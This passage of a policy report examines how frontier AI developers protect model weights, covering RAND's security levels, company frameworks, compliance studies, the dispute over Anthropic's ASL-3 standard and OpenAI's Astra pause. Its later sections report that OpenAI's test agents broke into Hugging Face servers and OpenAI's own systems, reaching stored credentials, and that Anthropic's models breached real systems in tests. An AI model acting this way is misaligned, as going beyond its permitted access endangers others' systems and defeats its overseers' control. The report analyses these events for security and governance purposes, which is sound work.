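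The timing is less satisfactory because Google carries out its full assessment before a model's first external release, and the weights could be stolen before that assessment. Google does apply security measures throughout a model's life, and "where appropriate" before the model reaches a threshold. How much these measures help depends on how good its ordinary security already is.

In practice, the tests may not give a clear answer. Anthropic activated stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without having established that the model needed them. The model did clearly better than its predecessor on tests related to weapons, and Anthropic could no longer rule out that it had crossed the threshold. The company explained that models take longer to assess as they get closer to a threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) reached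 a similar conclusion about Astra, a model the company had not yet released. Both companies treated doubt as a reason to act, which is much the safer policy for weights because somebody may copy them while a company waits for certainty.

### RAND's five levels

A framework also needs a way to describe how much security is enough. RAND's 2024 scale measures security by the attacker that a system should probably be able to stop.

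| Level | Attacker it should stop | RAND's rough picture of that attacker |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers after easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
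| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The biggest practical step is from SL3 to SL4, where the defender also has to protect against intelligence agencies. An agency can intercept communications, recruit staff and rely on legal protection in its own country, none of which a criminal group can easily do.

RAND also listed sample controls for each level, but warned that the lists were "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Google quotes this warning and adopts only RAND's goals, so it can choose its own controls. This is reasonable, because attackers change their methods. But when Google says a model has level 3 security, it is therefore predicting which attackers would fail, and outsiders have no checklist to compare that claim with.

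### How Google matches levels to abilities

| A Google model that can do this | Needs this level |
|---|---|
| Help people with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ |
| Help enough with high-impact cyber attacks to cause severe harm | 2+ |
| Change people's beliefs and behaviour enough to cause severe harm | 2+ |
| Speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates | 3 |
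| Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | 4 |

Google created level 2+ by taking RAND's SL2 and adding measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. These may include a dedicated insider-risk team, background checks, simulated attacks by advanced adversaries, and round-the-clock incident response. In the previous version of the framework, which METR quoted in December 2025, Google recommended level 2 for the same three abilities. The change is welcome because RAND expects a system to withstand insiders only from SL3 upwards.

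Google gives a reason for each choice. It argues that the people who would gain most from the model's help with weapons are unlikely to be good enough hackers to steal the weights. This assumes that the thief and the user are the same person. A criminal group able to break in could sell the weights to people who couldn't steal them themselves, so the argument seems weaker than Google suggests.

Google acknowledges that a well-resourced state might want a model that could help with cyber attacks. It still recommends level 2+ security, which RAND would not expect to stop such a state. Google argues that society can adapt, that defenders can use AI too, and that stronger security would slow innovation. This judgement may be correct, but it depends as much on the drawbacks of stronger security as on how dangerous a theft would be.

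Google is concerned that a thief could use a model that speeds up AI research to build more powerful models. It recommends only level 3 security at the first of its two thresholds for such models, because it expects most of the acceleration to come from whole systems of models and working practices, which a thief would not get by copying one file. It recommends level 4 once a model can replace a research team, and accepts that this may be expensive. Levels 3 and 4 may involve preventing any one person from gaining access alone, isolating the weights and strengthening data centres.

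Google allows two broad exceptions. It may accept weaker security if other models with similar abilities are no better protected, or if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. The first exception makes sense for a single model, because a thief who can easily take a rival's equivalent gains little from taking Google's. But if every developer reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the level of security for all of them. Google seems aware of this, since it says its recommendations are of limited use unless the whole industry adopts them.

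### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic groups its protections into its own AI Safety Levels (ASLs), whose numbers do not correspond to those of RAND's levels. ASL-2 protections should stop most opportunistic attackers. Under ASL-3, a model's weights should be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" at theft.

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is meant to protect against politically motivated hackers, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It does not cover states that specifically target Anthropic, or about ten private groups with state-level resources that can devise new attacks using flaws unknown to the software's maker. Anthropic excluded these attackers because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not add much to their ability to do harm. Apart from its treatment of insiders,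 ASL-3 comes close to RAND's SL3.

Anthropic narrowed the standard's protection against insiders on 14 May 2025, the same month it activated the standard. The policy had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). It now excludes any "sophisticated" insider, defined as someone who has access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The standard therefore still covers employees who would first have to break into those systems.

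In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic defends its position by arguing that the weapons danger comes mainly from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thinks this is more likely through a jailbreak, a prompting method that reliably gets round the model's refusals, than through theft. It adds that few employees would be capable of stealing a model. This is a fair account of the probabilities, but the company can patch a jailbreak within days or weeks, whereas it can't recall weights that an employee has posted online.

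The company's controls go further than its narrowed promise. Anyone who needs access to weights, however senior, must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. These controls make theft harder for the insiders whom the standard leaves out and for outsiders who have taken over an employee's account.

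Anthropic proposed two-party control in its July 2023 post, and by May 2025 this measure was one of more than 100 new controls. Other controls allow only approved software to run on company devices and require extra review of changes to sensitive code. Anthropic also uses decoys, and in October 2024 it planned to plant fake model weights to expose any intruder who opened them. Cloud companies and other partners that hold the models must provide equivalent protection, although critics dispute whether they do.

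Staffing is one part of the standard that is easy to check. Anthropic expected that meeting the standard would take 5 to 10 per cent of its employees, and in May 2025 it reported that 5.2 per cent worked on security and closely related jobs. It also acknowledged that its controls still had exceptions and workarounds, which it was trying to reduce.

### Why a slow connection protects a large file

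Most of these controls are ordinary good practice at security-conscious companies. Anthropic regarded one of them, a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, as more experimental.

The two-terabyte file of a trillion-parameter model holds 16 trillion bits. Dividing that number by the connection speed gives the time needed to copy the file.

| Outgoing speed | Time to copy two terabytes |
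|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days |

A thief could finish overnight at the highest speed, but at the lowest would have to keep up an unusual flow of data for more than two weeks without anyone noticing. If the security team cut the slower connection after three days, the thief would have about a sixth of the file, which would not run as a model. These figures are illustrative because Anthropic has not published its limit or the size of its models.

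A low limit need not slow service to customers, because text takes up little space. Ten megabits per second is enough for about 200,000 words of plain English every second. Research is harder to accommodate, since staff often have good reasons to move large amounts of data. Anthropic found that it had to learn where its data was going to impose the limit, which also helped it detect attacks.

A thief could cut the transfer from 18.5 days to 4.6 by storing each parameter in four bits instead of sixteen, which reduces the file to a quarter of its size, usually with some loss of quality. The limit also has to apply to all outbound connections combined, because ten separate connections at 10 megabits per second each would bring the time back below two days. A network limit doesn't stop someone from leaving the building with a drive, so a company still needs physical security.

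Anthropic called its bandwidth limits preliminary in May 2025. It expected to lower them until a thief would find it very difficult to copy the weights before being detected, even after seriously compromising the company's other systems. It thought it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. In the passage METR quotes, Microsoft similarly expects its most dangerous future models to need physical limits on bandwidth between the machines that hold the weights and the outside world.

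### What Anthropic promises now

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. On its own, Anthropic will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. For models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new kinds of these weapons, it promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more types of use.

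Anthropic recommends much more for the industry. Once models reach this second weapons threshold, or can automate the work of top research teams, it thinks developers would probably need security roughly in line with RAND's SL4. For automated research, it also wants protection against malicious insiders with the highest levels of access, including the chief executive. ASL-3 does not cover these insiders. But Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" these industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally".

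Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on all developers. If a careful company paused development to improve its security while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This argument has some merit, but it is less convincing for theft than for most other risks. When Anthropic secures its own weights, it removes one target whatever its rivals do, and the most attractive target if it has the most capable model.

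Anthropic has kept a conditional version of the pause. It will delay development as needed if it is clearly ahead in building a model that can automate AI research and it can't make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its competitors at that level have strong protections and its own are worse. These conditions are hard to meet, and Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether they apply.

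The policy also contains fewer specific controls. Anthropic found that listing controls in advance for future models was "overly rigid", and now prefers to ask what safety argument a developer should be able to make, and against which attackers. In exchange, it promises a public risk report every three to six months, describing the security measures in place and any notable changes since the previous report. It has also started research projects on unconventional ways to keep out the world's best-resourced attackers. These projects may matter a good deal in the long run, but they don't commit Anthropic to having such security by the time a model needs it.

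### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version dated 15 April 2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical. METR quotes the security practices that OpenAI requires for High models, which include threat modelling, several layers of defence, access management, secure development and audits. Critical models need safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release them. OpenAI therefore links weight security to how dangerous a model is, as paragraph III of the Seoul commitments suggested.

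OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026, mainly to explain how it meets new legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) described the older framework as still the foundation of its approach. The new document gives a clearer list of controls on weights than the company gave the UK in 2023. OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights in storage and in transit, monitors them continuously, logs access and requires approval from more than one person. It limits the rate at which staff can query the parameters through internal interfaces. It also screens employees and contractors, and runs models in isolated environments that restrict outgoing traffic by default.

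An inspector could verify nearly all of the controls on OpenAI's list. But OpenAI doesn't connect the list to the three risk tiers set out earlier in the same document, so a reader can't tell whether a tier 3 model gets better protection than a tier 1 model. OpenAI also doesn't name the kind of outside attacker the controls should stop.

OpenAI had expected to update the older framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it had not done so by August 2026, when it found that it could not rule out that level for Astra. Shortly before that, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

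On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described the company's response. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. A significant number of Astra workloads also remained paused until OpenAI could move them to environments that met a new security standard.

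This largely followed the process described in the frameworks. A worrying test result led to stricter security requirements, and work stopped until they were met. But OpenAI's main aim was to keep its models from breaking out, and it did not mention the theft of weights. Isolated networks and fewer standing permissions help prevent both, but a system that contains a model well may still be vulnerable to theft by an employee with a valid login.

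Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework as its models approached or reached the critical thresholds, and introducing security safeguards earlier in development. Earlier safeguards would particularly help protect model weights. OpenAI could also use the rewrite to name the attackers it intends to keep out, as Anthropic did.

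### Meta's and Amazon's frameworks

Meta's current framework is less specific than its first. In the first version, as METR quotes it, Meta would limit access to a High-risk model to "a core research team" and access to a Critical-risk model to "a small number of experts". In version 2, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta promises to "initiate protocols for heightened access controls" in both cases. It is much harder to check whether access controls are "heightened" than to count the people who have access.

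Meta also leaves itself more room to fall short where the consequences would be worse. It promises to prevent tampering and theft for High models, but for Critical models, which are more dangerous, it promises to do so only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Meta probably added this condition because it doubts that anyone can guarantee security against the strongest attackers.

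Meta explains a difficulty that the other companies mostly don't address. It says that strictly limiting access to a dangerous model's weights is "functionally incompatible with continued active development", because a team has to work with the model to develop it. Meta would continue developing a Critical model only after putting safeguards in place and confirming that they reduce the risk to a moderate level.

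It also promises baseline protection for weights against insiders and outsiders, and an overview of its weight security in the report published with each frontier release. The Seoul clause on weights did not require companies to publish such an overview.

Amazon presents its framework as consistent with its Seoul commitments. The framework sets three Critical Capability Thresholds, covering weapons, cyber attacks and automated AI research. When a model crosses one, Amazon will apply security measures to prevent unauthorised access to the weights, and it won't release the model until the safeguards are adequate.

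Amazon's 2023 answer did not make clear whether it encrypted its models. In a later description of its existing controls, Amazon says that for models developed on its own cloud, it encrypts stored model data, including the intermediate copies saved during training, and temporary copies used for experiments. Staff who work with models must belong to an approved group and log in from a company-managed device with a hardware token. Some sensitive operations require two people. Amazon also monitors employees' use of sensitive resources for unusual patterns.

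Amazon's framework is vaguer about what changes when a model crosses a threshold. It describes today's controls as a baseline for "more advanced security approaches" that Amazon is still designing. It names neither those approaches nor the attackers they should stop, so it is unclear how much security would improve once a model crosses the threshold.

### The five frameworks compared

| Company | What triggers stronger security | Attackers it names | Main controls on weights |
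|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Five critical levels of ability | At 2+, insiders and well-resourced private groups; higher levels follow RAND | Insider-risk team, background checks, simulated attacks; more isolation at higher levels |
| Anthropic | Ability to help make chemical or biological weapons | For ASL-3, criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, some insiders and untargeted state campaigns | Two-party approval, limits on outgoing data, approved software only, decoys |
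| OpenAI | High and Critical thresholds in the 2025 framework; no link to tiers in the 2026 one | Insiders; no level of outside attacker | Encryption, multi-party approval, logging, restricted outgoing traffic |
| Meta | High and Critical risk | Insiders and outsiders, with no level given | "Heightened" access controls |
| Amazon | Three critical thresholds | Insiders; no level of outside attacker | Encryption, hardware tokens, isolated networks, two people for some operations |

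OpenAI and Amazon mostly describe controls, while Google mostly describes goals. Anthropic's ASL-3 report is the most informative of these documents because it describes both, so a reader can ask whether the controls would stop the attackers it lists.

### Who has published a framework

Ten of the sixteen companies that signed in Seoul have frameworks on METR's list of twelve: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The other two frameworks belong to Magic, which builds coding models, and the chip company NVIDIA. The six original signatories not on the list are IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Four more companies had joined the commitments by December 2025, making twenty.

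Some of the companies that did not publish a framework may no longer build frontier models, or may intend to publish their weights. Either would be a reason to expect a short framework, but the companies had still promised to publish one.

METR treats weight security as one of nine common elements of company frameworks and quotes what each company wrote about it. By METR's count, only Naver's framework lacks this element, even though Naver signed the Seoul clause on weights. This may not break the commitments, since paragraph III offers weight security only as an example.

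The count of eleven doesn't measure quality, since METR records whether a policy includes an element, not how strong it is. NVIDIA says only that it will initially restrict access to essential staff and ensure "rigorous security protocols", and it gets the same credit as Anthropic. Nine of the twelve companies define capability thresholds, and all nine also cover weight security, so nine is probably the better count of how many have adopted the approach agreed in Seoul. METR's comparison predates the current Google, Anthropic and Meta frameworks, so some of its quotations are out of date.

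### Do the frameworks fill the gaps in the UK catalogue?

The catalogue's most serious omission was the kind of attacker developers should defend against, which several companies have now specified. Besides Google and Anthropic, these include Microsoft, which METR quotes as aiming to stop most cybercrime groups and insiders from stealing high-risk models. xAI writes that it can already keep its critical model information from "a motivated non-state actor". G42 has the most demanding written target, a top security level that should resist concerted state-backed attempts. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, three of the largest developers, still don't specify how capable an outside attacker they are preparing for.

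Most companies that specify which attackers their security should withstand do not include a state that has singled them out. They are at least honest about this limit, and governments can use it to see where they may have to help, since few private companies can hold off a foreign intelligence service for long on their own.

The frameworks do better on ordinary controls. The catalogue's security chapter didn't mention encryption, two-person approval or limits on outgoing data, but all three now appear in at least one company's description of its current practice. The government also gave no advice on the copies of weights that accumulate during training. Amazon encrypts them, and Anthropic's ASL-2 standard restricts copies to approved systems. Amazon's machines also have features that protect data while a program is using it.

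Verification has improved less. The catalogue had no test for whether a company had followed its security practices, and companies still mostly judge this for themselves. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard calls for independent checks of its threat assessment, audits of a sample of controls, and test attacks by outside experts of proven skill. Google tests its infrastructure with simulated break-ins, and OpenAI uses both audits and simulated break-ins. These checks are useful, but each company decides whether its results are good enough to continue.

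Meta has the most developed rule on publishing weights, which the catalogue's security chapter did not cover. When it considers an open release, it tests the model on the assumption that an adversary will train it further to bring out dangerous abilities. If the model poses a high risk in those tests, Meta won't publish it unless safeguards bring the risk down to moderate. Google leaves itself more discretion, since it can publish if it decides that the benefits outweigh the risks.

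The catalogue's strongest idea was that merely possessing some models might be dangerous, so a company should have its security ready before training one. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve frameworks, but not in Amazon's or xAI's, though both companies set capability thresholds. Amazon promises not to release a model until it can adequately safeguard it, but it could keep training the model and storing its weights in the meantime.

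## Have the companies kept the commitment?

The largest signatories have probably kept the clause on weights as written. It commits them only to "invest" in protection, and companies of their size all spend money on security. It's much harder to tell from the public evidence whether that protection would stop a capable thief.

### What can outsiders check?

It is fairly easy to check whether a company's public documents describe specific controls for weight security. But the documents don't reliably show how secure the weights are, because a company can guard its weights well without saying so, or describe good controls and apply them badly. A company that publishes nothing about weight security doesn't clearly break the Seoul commitments, because the duty to report publicly doesn't cover the clause on weights.

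Spending is a more direct measure of what the companies promised, but outsiders know less about it. Anthropic's figure of 5.2 per cent of staff in security jobs covers all of its security work, not only the protection of model weights, and outsiders cannot confirm it. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that raising the security of its research systems had "incurred great cost and delays", but gave no amount.

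Even the company may not know whether its protection works. Penetration tests can help it find out, but the company decides who tests and what they may attack, and the public rarely sees the results. Outsiders can't tell whether nobody has tried to steal a company's weights, the company has stopped every attempt, or the weights have been stolen without the company noticing.

### What companies had disclosed by the end of 2024

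*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed check of what companies have published. It scored the fifteen companies that signed the White House commitments in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. Nine of these sixteen companies also signed the Seoul commitments, which repeat the White House heading on model weights.

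The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, three of them about weights. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. They counted only what a company had published about itself by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. To earn the three points on weights, a company had to show that:

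- it had security controls that specifically protected weights, beyond good general cyber security;
- it had a programme for detecting insider threats to its models or AI services;
- it let only authorised staff who needed the weights for their work reach them, since limits on access to data or code did not count.

| Seoul signatory | Security controls on weights | Insider threat programme | Limited access to weights | Score |
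|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | 67% |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes | 67% |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | 67% |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | 33% |
| Google | No | No | Yes | 33% |
| Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta | No | No | No | 0% |

These nine companies earned 8 of the 27 available points. Wang and colleagues report an average score across all sixteen companies of 17% in their summary and 23% in their detailed results. The difference comes from Palantir, which received full marks in the detailed results because the researchers did not consider it a frontier developer, but which the summary lists among eleven companies with no points. By either figure, the companies did worse on weight security than on any of their other seven commitments.

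The companies scored zero for different reasons. Meta said it intended to limit access and detect insider threats but gave no evidence that it had done so. IBM sold relevant security services but did not clearly say that it used them for its own Granite models. Inflection restricted access to data and code but did not mention weights. Cohere gave access to its cloud infrastructure only to employees who needed it, but the researchers decided that this was not the same as limiting access to weights.

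The decision on Cohere seems harsh, because if a company keeps its weights on that infrastructure, the restriction probably protects them too. Google and Amazon also got no point for insider threats, although their 2023 answers to the UK described staff who investigate insiders, because the researchers wanted evidence related to the companies' current models, Gemini and Nova. A strict rule makes the scores easier to compare, but a company that scored zero may still have had protection, since the score means only that the researchers found no adequate published evidence.

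The choice of model also matters. Wang and colleagues judged each company by its flagship model, and anyone can download the weights of Meta's (Llama 3.3) and IBM's (Granite 3.0). The commitment covered those weights only until their release, so Meta and IBM had less to protect and less reason to describe how they protected it.

Wang and colleagues accepted that the companies had promised public reports on their models' abilities and limits, not on their security, and that disclosing everything about security defences could weaken them. But at least one developer had met each of the three tests, and the researchers took this as a sign that the others could safely disclose more. This is a good argument, because telling the public that only authorised staff can reach the weights reveals very little.

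The scores are almost two years old, and the companies have published a good deal since. Anthropic's current rules on access to weights should earn it the third point, and Amazon's newer description of its controls might earn it all three. The low scores in 2024 may therefore be due as much to limited documentation as to limited action by the companies.

Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, saying what they did to meet each part and whether they would have done so anyway. The answer to the second question would be especially useful for model weights, because companies had commercial reasons to protect them before anyone asked for a commitment.

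### Trackers that leave security out

The White House study didn't cover the seven companies that made the promise for the first time in Seoul, including Mistral, Samsung and xAI. Other groups have graded some of these companies, but mostly on different questions.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, published a tracker of the Seoul commitments shortly after the deadline for safety frameworks. It found that most of the sixteen signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fully kept the promise to adopt policies with "red lines" for severe risks. The tracker is useful evidence about the frameworks, but a company could keep that promise with a framework that barely mentions model weights.

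The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader and more recent. For its July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Mistral and xAI, both Seoul signatories, failed. The experts graded six areas, from risk assessment to information sharing. Security is not one of these areas, so a company's overall grade is weak evidence of how well it guards its weights.

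Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the experts concluded Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development at dangerous thresholds, which the experts called "moving the goalposts". This finding bears on weight security because, without such a promise, a company that can't protect a dangerous model can keep building it.

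### OpenAI's report on itself

OpenAI assessed its own record before the Paris summit of February 2025 in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*. It wrote that it had made "significant investments in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" to protect its research infrastructure, including "proprietary and unreleased model weights". This repeats its Seoul promise to invest in those safeguards, changed only to the past tense and with the word "significant" added.

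A statement like this is hard to dispute because OpenAI didn't say how much it had invested or whether it had spent more because of the commitment. Wang and colleagues found the same problem in other companies' accounts of their own compliance, which were often very general and came without proof. They preferred an Anthropic page that lists each of the company's voluntary commitments beside the actions it has taken, but they didn't treat it as evidence that Anthropic had met the commitments.

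OpenAI listed strict access controls, penetration tests by its own staff and outsiders, and a bug bounty, which together protect its training environments and "high value algorithmic secrets". The Seoul clause covers only weights, so OpenAI was doing more than it had promised by also protecting its research methods. It also linked to an account of the security of its research supercomputers, which was stronger evidence than the self-report because it described specific systems. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI credit for one of them, a service called AccessManager that controls which staff can reach weights and other sensitive resources.

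OpenAI was weakest on insider threats. Wang and colleagues found no published evidence of an insider threat detection programme up to the end of 2024. A few weeks later OpenAI reported investing in insider threat safeguards, but the only ones it specified were access controls. It may well have had a good programme that it preferred not to describe. OpenAI disclosed more in its May 2026 framework.

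### Does Anthropic meet its own standard?

Critics dispute whether Anthropic meets the ASL-3 standard in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, made the case against the company in November 2025 in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*.

Habryka starts from the fact that ASL-3 is meant to protect against corporate espionage teams. Customers can use Claude through Amazon's and Google's clouds in many regions, and Anthropic had just announced that Microsoft would offer it too. Copies of the weights are therefore stored on machines owned by Anthropic's competitors. Habryka argued that if a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, the company's own team could physically reach the machines, and could alter the access logs or redirect a new copy of the model to a machine of its choice.

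A model's weights have to be in a machine's memory while the model runs, and it is extremely hard to stop someone with unlimited physical access to the machine from reading them. Anthropic had itself described the measures data centres would need to take to make this much harder. Habryka believed that most of those measures weren't yet standard practice, and concluded that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy.

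He complained that Anthropic had promised protection it didn't seem to have, though he didn't think it was being especially reckless. He put the chance that Google, Amazon or Microsoft had a team capable of such a theft at about 50 per cent, and the chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6 per cent.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, was one of two people at the company who replied. He wrote that ASL-3 protections applied everywhere Anthropic deployed its models, with no exceptions for cloud companies, but said he couldn't discuss particular partners. Habryka asked whether this meant that none of the partners could extract the weights, even on an executive's orders. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered briefly that a May 2025 policy change, which excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard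 covers, dealt with the concern.

Holden Karnofsky also thought the policy didn't cover this kind of theft. He doubted that cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that executives would approve it until AI was far more capable. His main concern with models at this level was that terrorists, alone or in small groups, might use them, and he thought theft by a cloud company would add little to that danger.

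These replies don't fit together very well. If the protection is strong enough to stop the partners, Anthropic doesn't need to argue that they are outside the policy.

Karnofsky and Habryka then disagreed about who counts as an insider. Anthropic's definition of a sophisticated insider depends on access to systems that process the weights. Karnofsky thought this could include people at partner companies, and cited a CISA definition of insider threats. Habryka pointed out that Anthropic's list of attackers refers to "internal employees", and said nobody he had asked outside Anthropic shared Karnofsky's reading. He estimated that this reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the standard, when readers had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied that he didn't think thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to weights. He later added that the standard did cover partners'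 employees who could reach the machines but weren't authorised to access the weights. His impression was that Anthropic was well protected against them, but he said that the judgement was not his to make and that he didn't know all the details.

Habryka has the better argument about the wording. Anthropic's policy deals with partners' data centres separately from its own staff. If a partner's employees counted as insiders, Anthropic would also narrow its promise with every new hosting deal. Karnofsky is more convincing on the size of the risk, since a cloud company caught stealing a customer's model would endanger a very large business. Habryka himself compared the likely scandal to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests.

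It remains unclear whether someone at a cloud company could copy the weights unnoticed. Clinton may have been confident for good technical reasons that he couldn't make public. An outside expert could inspect the arrangements at a few data centres and publish only the conclusion, which would tell the public a great deal without giving a thief much help. Karnofsky said he would press for clearer wording in the next version of the policy. Clearer wording would help readers understand the promise, but they would still have to take Anthropic's word that it was keeping it.

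### The Astra pause

In August 2026 OpenAI delayed work on Astra because its security wasn't ready. OpenAI could not rule out that the model met its Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. Some training was already on hold after the Hugging Face break-in in July.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July break-in | Paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's |
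| 7 August | Paused Astra work that didn't meet stricter security requirements |
| 18 August | Reported that its largest planned training run and many Astra workloads were still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

This is the clearest case so far of a signatory acting as paragraphs III and IV of the Seoul commitments suggest, by making further work on a dangerous model depend on security. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety concerns. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the release had been delayed by "a certain number of weeks". OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run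 the monitored models.

Protecting weights was part of the plan, though not the main part. The controls that OpenAI announced on 7 August included "enhanced model weight protections and encryption", alongside isolated test environments and restricted network access. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, listed "checkpoint encryption" among the steps the company had taken. Checkpoints are the copies of a model that developers save during training. OpenAI had already said in May that it encrypted unreleased weights, and it didn't explain whether the new encryption was stronger or covered copies that the old encryption had missed.

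OpenAI had good reason to protect Astra's weights in particular. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and used them to take control of the computer running it. The company planned to give only selected users access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, but someone who stole the weights could ignore that restriction.

OpenAI both wrote the requirements and decided when it had met them. Forlini noted on 18 August that outsiders could hardly judge whether the new protections were adequate, because OpenAI had not yet published a full technical account of the Hugging Face break-in. They could see that work had stopped and restarted, but not how much safer the weights had become in between.

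The pause is also relevant to Anthropic's argument against stopping while rivals carry on, which Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) recalled. OpenAI stopped some of its work anyway and released Astra less than four weeks after announcing the pause. A leading company can evidently tolerate a delay of that length. Security against the most capable states could take far longer to build, and it's unclear whether any company would wait for it.

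### Thefts, imitation and break-ins

A confirmed theft of model weights would be the strongest evidence that a company's security had failed. The International AI Safety Report identified none as of December 2025. The leaks from Meta and Mistral that RAND cited both took place before the Seoul summit, so they don't show that any company broke its Seoul commitment.

In September 2026 three American agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, said that six AI companies based in China had used large-scale distillation to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation means training one model on another's answers, without taking the original's weights. Seoul signatories make all four models, but the weight clause doesn't cover this kind of copying. The Chinese companies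 may have chosen distillation because the weights were well guarded, or just because it is much easier than a break-in. Either way, the warning shows that well-organised groups want these models' capabilities.

The Hugging Face incident is better evidence about security inside a signatory. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and also got into OpenAI's own systems, where they reached hundreds of stored secrets. "Secrets" usually means passwords, keys and other credentials. Intruders often use these to move from an unimportant machine to a valuable one, so the breach matters for weight security even if no agent accessed a weight file. Axios reported that Anthropic had also found evidence of its own models breaching real systems during tests.

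When companies promised "insider threat safeguards" in 2023 and 2024, they were presumably thinking of dishonest employees. AI agents that can run code inside a company's network now pose a similar problem. Screening and background checks don't protect against these agents, but limited permissions and careful monitoring should work for both agents and employees.

OpenAI's monitoring was too slow in this case. Fortune reported that the company learned of the attack on Hugging Face a week after it happened. At 100 megabits per second, a thief could copy a two-terabyte weight file three times in a week.

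OpenAI now aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour by a model, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30. At one gigabit per second, less than a quarter of the same file could be transferred out in that hour. The system would be a great improvement if it works as intended, but OpenAI designed it to watch its models. Catching an employee who copies the weights would depend on other controls, such as the access logs and shared approvals OpenAI described in May.

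## Have governments made weight security binding since Seoul?

The European Union legally requires developers to secure the most capable models, with large fines for those that fail to. California requires big developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights and to follow what they publish. The UK government issued a voluntary code in January 2025 and promised a law, but as of early December 2026 no British rule required a frontier developer to protect its weights.

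### One sentence on weights in the UK code

The UK's technology department opened a consultation on the cyber security of AI on 15 May 2024, six days before the companies signed in Seoul. The government published the resulting *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* on 31 January 2025. It has 13 principles and covers all kinds of AI systems. Like a technical standard, the code uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, but the requirements apply only to organisations that choose to follow it.

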